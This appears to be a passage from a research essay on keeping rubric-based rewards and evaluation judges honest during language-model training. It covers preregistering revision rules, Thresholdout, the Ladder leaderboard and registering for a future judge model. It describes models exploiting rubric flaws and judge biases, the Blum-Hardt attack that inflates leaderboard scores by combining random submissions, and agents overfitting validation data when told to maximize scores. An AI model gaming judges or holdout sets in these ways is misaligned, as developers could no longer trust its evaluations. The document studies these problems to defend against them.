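All these methods assume that a better list of criteria can be found. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, disputes a similar assumption about AI systems that review scientific papers. Their developers have proposed checking for preregistration, replicability and robust results. Hullman argues that no stable set of detectable criteria identifies good science in every context, because scientific standards conflict, change over time and depend on what people value. Simplicity and accuracy conflicted, for example, when Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than its rival but at first less accurate. A false result can also replicate reliably if every study shares the same measurement problem. And once reviewers reward a signal, authors will put more effort into producing it.

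Part of this argument doesn't apply to a rubric written for one prompt. A rubric for a question about treating a minor burn can mention water and ice because it doesn't have to work for other topics. It only has to rank the answers that a particular model is likely to give, and a doctor could probably list most of what matters. Reusable rubrics are much closer to what Hullman criticizes, and in Rezaei's experiments, general requirements did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

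Keeping a rubric fixed is a problem for both medical answers and short stories. Before training, advice to see a doctor may be a sign of a careful answer. Once the model adds it to every answer, the same advice may be padding that no longer indicates quality, even though the criterion hasn't changed. Good readers disagree about what they want from a short story, so even a rubric that nobody exploits will favor some tastes over others.

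Hullman argues that reviewers can still use signals, but that developers should state what each signal is meant to show, which decision it will affect, when it could mislead, and how authors might adapt to it. In a worked example based on psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated was useful for judging the effect's strength relative to the noise, but not for judging whether its direction was right. Rubric writers could keep similar notes, for example on when advice to see a doctor stops being a sign of caution.

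### Committing to a procedure for revision

Hullman also repeats Devezer's point that an analysis chosen after seeing the data can be valid if the inference allows for that choice. A developer can likewise let the rubric change but fix the way it changes. If $\phi_t$ is the rubric at step $t$ and $D_t$ is the evidence collected by then, the revised rubric is

$$\phi_{t+1}=g(\phi_t,D_t).$$

The developer commits to $g$, the rule for revision, before training begins.

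Repairing a rubric before training resembles a pilot study, so developers should keep the prompts and answers they used for repairs out of the final evaluation. But an invented attack may not resemble what the model will do. Lyu and colleagues found that models first exploit flaws that match patterns they already tend to produce. A short, discarded training run would be closer to a pilot because it would reveal what this model exploits. The developer could then repair the rubric and restart training from the original model.

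Revising a rubric by hand during training is more like making a dated amendment to a trial's plan. A developer could defend the revision much as the PATHWAY-2 team defended its change of outcomes, by recording the new rubric before seeing how it affects the model's evaluation score. Scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable, but the developer can keep some old answers and score them under both versions.

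Rubric Dropout comes closest to a plan that fixes a decision rule. Its random subsets of criteria depend only on the prompt's identifier and the step number, so an auditor could work out which criteria counted at any point. PReMISE also sets two definite conditions for accepting new wording. OnlineRubrics follows a fixed procedure too, but its central step is asking a language model what the rubric has missed, which leaves far more to the model's judgment.

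For the medical rubrics in the previous section, a developer might commit to a procedure like this:

1. Every 25 steps, reference judges check the credits that the training judge has newly given on 300 separate prompts. The rubric comes up for revision only if they reject more than 30%.
2. Whoever proposes the revision sees the rejected credits, but not the model's score on the final evaluation.
3. The exploiting answers must lose credit under the new wording, answers that doctors have rated as good must keep theirs, and agreement between judges may not fall by more than a stated amount.
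4. A short trial run with the new rubric must not make answers less accurate or more overconfident.
5. The new rubric applies only to later answers, and the rubric for the final evaluation never changes.
6. The developer allows at most four revisions, logs each one with its date and reason, and stops training if the problem remains.

The numbers are only examples, and a pilot run would help set them. The reference judges could also be wrong or fail to detect a new kind of deception, so someone should still read a sample of answers at each check.

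Revision becomes post hoc judgment again when the developer's preferred result can influence the rule. This happens if the developer lowers the 30% threshold after a disappointing evaluation, or writes five new rubrics and keeps the one that gives the model the highest score. Choosing the rubric this way inflates the score, just as a judge's choice among five criteria does. An AI agent that proposes the revisions can introduce the same bias if it sees the final score.

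The rule will sometimes fail to cover a serious problem. If a model starts giving dangerous advice that the rubric rewards, the developer shouldn't wait for the next scheduled check to revise the rubric. As with a justified departure from a registered plan, the developer can make the revision, say that it fell outside the procedure, and report the final model's scores under both the old and new rubrics.

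## Criteria that are consulted many times

A registered trial normally tests its primary outcome once. After the planned test, nobody can adjust the drug and try it again on the same patients. A training reward, by contrast, is meant to be used repeatedly, and each score changes what the model writes next. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model went through 12,519 prompts five times, and the judge scored several answers to each prompt on every pass. With eight answers per prompt on each pass, that would be about 500,000 scores.

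Developers also consult their checks repeatedly. If they look at a reference score every 25 steps and use it to decide when to stop or which criterion to rewrite, the score starts to shape the model too. The theory of adaptive data analysis covers this situation, where later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

### A high score on random labels

A holdout set is data that developers keep out of training so that they can test models on it. Suppose someone chooses $k$ models before looking at a holdout set of $n$ examples. The chance that any model's measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most

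$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 holdout examples and 95% confidence, the error is at most 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Testing many models therefore adds little to the possible error if they are all fixed in advance. These bounds no longer apply once someone uses the first scores to choose the next model, because that model then depends on the holdout set.

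Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much this matters. The hidden labels are coin flips, so no model can really do better than 50%. The attacker needs no data at all:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses and note the scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each example, submit the majority vote of the lists kept.

With 4,000 labels, the kept lists are right 50.6% of the time on average, by luck. The majority vote combines these small advantages, giving an expected score of about $\Phi(\sqrt{k/(\pi n)})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

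| Random lists submitted | Expected score of the best single list | Expected score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

Picking the best of many fixed lists inflates the score by less than 3 points, but combining the lists after seeing their scores inflates it by 21 points. This happens even though only the final submission depends on the earlier results.

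Careful analysts can do the same thing without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables that were pure noise. In a procedure most people would call validation, the analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, confirmed each one on the holdout set, and built a classifier from 500 of those that passed. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. About 5% of the noise variables pass both checks by luck, which is roughly the 500 the analyst needed.

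### Thresholdout

Preregistration avoids the problem by having the researcher ask once. Dwork's team instead lets the analyst keep asking and limits how much each answer reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, holds both the training set and the holdout set, while the analyst sees only the training set. A question can be the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as how often a classifier is right. The algorithm also has a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and it works as follows:

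1. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, calculate the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold, plus fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average with some noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

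Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and a classifier scores 63% on the training set. If it scores 62% on the holdout set, Thresholdout normally returns 63%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 50% on the holdout set instead, Thresholdout returns a figure near 50% and uses one unit of the budget.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing one holdout example hardly changes the probability of any sequence of answers. The analyst therefore learns too little about individual examples to fit a model to their quirks.

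Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ questions is within $\tau$ of the truth if the holdout set has at least

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

examples. The first factor is roughly what $m$ fixed questions would need anyway. The guarantee lasts until the analyst has asked $B$ questions on which the training average is wrong by more than $\tau/2$. The holdout examples must also be independent draws from the population of interest, and the analyst must have no other access to them.

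The constants hidden in the $O$ are enormous. For 1,000 questions, an error of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the proof requires about 69 million holdout examples, compared with about 2,100 if the questions were fixed in advance. Dwork's team did not intend those values for direct use. They chose much looser settings in the noise simulation, and Thresholdout still kept the reported accuracy close to 50%. When they made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

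### The Ladder

Competition websites such as Kaggle have a simpler need. A leaderboard has to be right about each team's best entry, and it can be vague about the rest. The Ladder uses this to reveal less:

1. Set a margin $\eta$, such as one percentage point.
2. Calculate the error rate of each new submission on the holdout set.
3. If it beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
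4. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

If a team's best error rate is 30%, a submission with 29.5% leaves the board unchanged, while one with 28.4% appears as 28%. The published score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so few different sequences of published scores are possible, however many models the team submits. Blum and Hardt use this to show that the error grows at most in proportion to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack above produces an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{k/n}$ by ten but raises $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ by only 11%.

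The attack fails because new best scores become rare. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight on average beat every list before them, so the attacker can combine that many instead of about 500. Honest competitors lose little. When Blum and Hardt recalculated a real Kaggle leaderboard from 1,785 submissions, using a version that sets its own margin, a few of the top ten changed places, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

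One weakness is that a competitor can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the holdout data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder's assumption of a single ranking is another weakness, and it matters more for rubrics, because when a benchmark has several criteria, the best model depends on how they are weighted. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the holdout data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the $\sqrt{k}$ scale needed to answer every question.

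They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw the scores on every task for any submission that no earlier one had dominated. The combined rule ranked first on the reused questions, but not on held-out ones, in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 48% of trials, so showing only records is weak protection by itself. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate to 8% when the attacker saw overall scores, but only to 67% when it saw task scores.

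In Allouah and Duchi's theory, a rubric with fixed weights counts as one criterion, however many items it contains, as long as people see only the total score. This is another reason to set the weights in advance. The rubric no longer counts as one criterion if a developer studies the score on each item to decide what to improve.

### How much ordinary reuse distorts results

Researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and the damage seems much smaller than these attacks would suggest. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the drops seemed to come mostly from differences between the old and new images.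 Those classifiers predate today's language models, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

Fregonara's team ran a more direct test by training 36,000 models on two image or signal tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings, such as the learning rate, and compared choosing the best setting on separate data with choosing it on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every task, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons reported in most detail, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the inflation was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same setting. Rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage.

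Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. That goes too far for comparisons between teams, since a team that tunes this way gains an advantage over one that doesn't. Their language models were also small, with at most 142 million parameters.

Blum and Hardt suggested that reuse does little harm because researchers mostly respond to clear improvements, so they in effect apply the Ladder to themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI research agents built on Claude. The agents developed models for eight tasks, including language modeling and reward modeling. Some saw the full validation score after each attempt, while others learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. On held-out data, the second group did as well as the first or slightly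 better in all eight tasks.

Neither group overfitted noticeably. Bertran's team thinks this is because good strategies are short. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent that received a 32-token summary of a strategy and never saw the validation data came close to or beat the original result. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular data set.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The fresh agents reproduced none of those 38 results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

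This is reassuring about a developer who tries a few hundred training recipes, but less so about the training itself, which adjusts billions of parameters in response to hundreds of thousands of scores. There is no obvious reason that the result of that training should fit into 32 tokens. Allouah and Duchi also leave open how far ordinary development has distorted benchmarks with many criteria.

### Committing to a judge that doesn't exist yet

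Thresholdout and the Ladder need someone to control access to the holdout set, but nobody controls access to a released language model in this way. A researcher can try fifty prompts on it in private and then preregister the one that gives the desired result. Vaccaro wants registrations to disclose how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, which helps only if the researchers report this honestly.

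*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a commitment that doesn't rely on honesty in this way:

1. The researchers develop the whole procedure on existing models, with as much trial and error as they like.
2. They register the prompts, settings, analysis and rules for invalid answers, together with a definition of which future models will qualify.
3. They wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
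4. They run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The definition in the second step has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so that the researchers don't have to accept a poor model.

The team tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, models decided which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, using 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to pick the second day at least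 53% of the time.

| Test | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| The registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The first two rows cover all the models, most of which were already available when the team registered the study. The last row covers Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. Seven hacks are too few to give a precise rate.

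The 73% failure rate should also be compared with a baseline. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) crossed the 53% line. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail on the next model, which is close to the observed rate. A hack that worked on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other combination to work on the next. The benefit of registering in advance is clearer when compared with what a researcher could do otherwise. Someone free to search all 11 combinations could have found a successful hack on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers, while a hack registered in advance worked on the next model only 27% of the time.

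The 53% threshold is also easy to pass. With 100 pairs, a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 44 hacks reached that, and neither did so on the next model. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about small biases than about the strong false findings that someone might publish.

Registering the strongest hack, or the one that had worked most often, helped somewhat, but at least 60% of the hacks chosen this way still failed. When the team considered one company's models at a time, at least half failed. The procedure didn't seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a second run of the original model.

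The main drawback is the wait for a new model, which would have averaged 14.5 days (median 10.3) for someone who registered on a random day during the study period. If the new model fails to give usable answers, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the diary task, the wait starts again. Researchers could still register many versions in private and report one, as they can with ordinary preregistration. The evidence so far comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each.

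### What can be hidden from a model in training

The Ladder would not work as a training reward, because a judge that reported only new record scores would give nearly every answer to a prompt the same reward. Adding noise, as Thresholdout does, doesn't help either, because random errors average out during training while the judge's consistent biases remain.

A more basic problem is that Thresholdout and the Ladder protect against luck in which examples the holdout set contains, but not against a judge's consistent errors. A judge that gives credit for half-met criteria will do so on new prompts too, as happened on the test prompts of Mahmoud and colleagues.

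Scoring a random part of the rubric can work inside training, although the model is still eventually scored on every criterion. The other protections discussed so far suit the checks around training, where developers need to know whether the model has improved but don't need to give it a score.

The obvious place for them is a reference judge kept out of training. Yang and colleagues consulted theirs every 20 steps, or 30 times in a run of 600 steps. Developers could have the reference judge report only whether the latest version beats the best so far, and limit the number of improvements it may report. Bertran and colleagues give a bound for this arrangement. After $j$ improvements in at most $t$ checks on $n$ prompts, the reported score is within

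$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{t-1}{j-1},$$

of the score the same judge would give across all such prompts, where $\delta_j$ is the allowed chance of error at that improvement. With 30 checks, at most five improvements and 95% confidence overall, the margin at the fifth improvement is 16 points for the 300 prompts that Mahmoud's team used at each check, and 7 points for all 1,391 of its medical test prompts. The panel's score in the weak judge's medical run rose by only about 13 points, so 300 prompts would be too few to guarantee that the gain was real. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error would probably be much smaller.

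For the final evaluation, developers could use a judge that hasn't been released yet. They would register the rubric, the prompts and the rule for choosing the judge, then finish training. The first qualifying model that another company releases after training ends would score the results. Developers couldn't have trained their model against that judge or tried the judge in private.

A new judge may still share old weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did in Liu's experiment. Training on half a million scores also offers far more chances to exploit a judge's weaknesses than searching through 11 combinations, so the 73% figure can't be applied to training. Once developers have trained again in response to the new judge's scores, that judge is no longer new, so the next final evaluation needs another one. The 20 models in the experiment came out about two weeks apart on average, so the wait for a new judge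 would usually be short.
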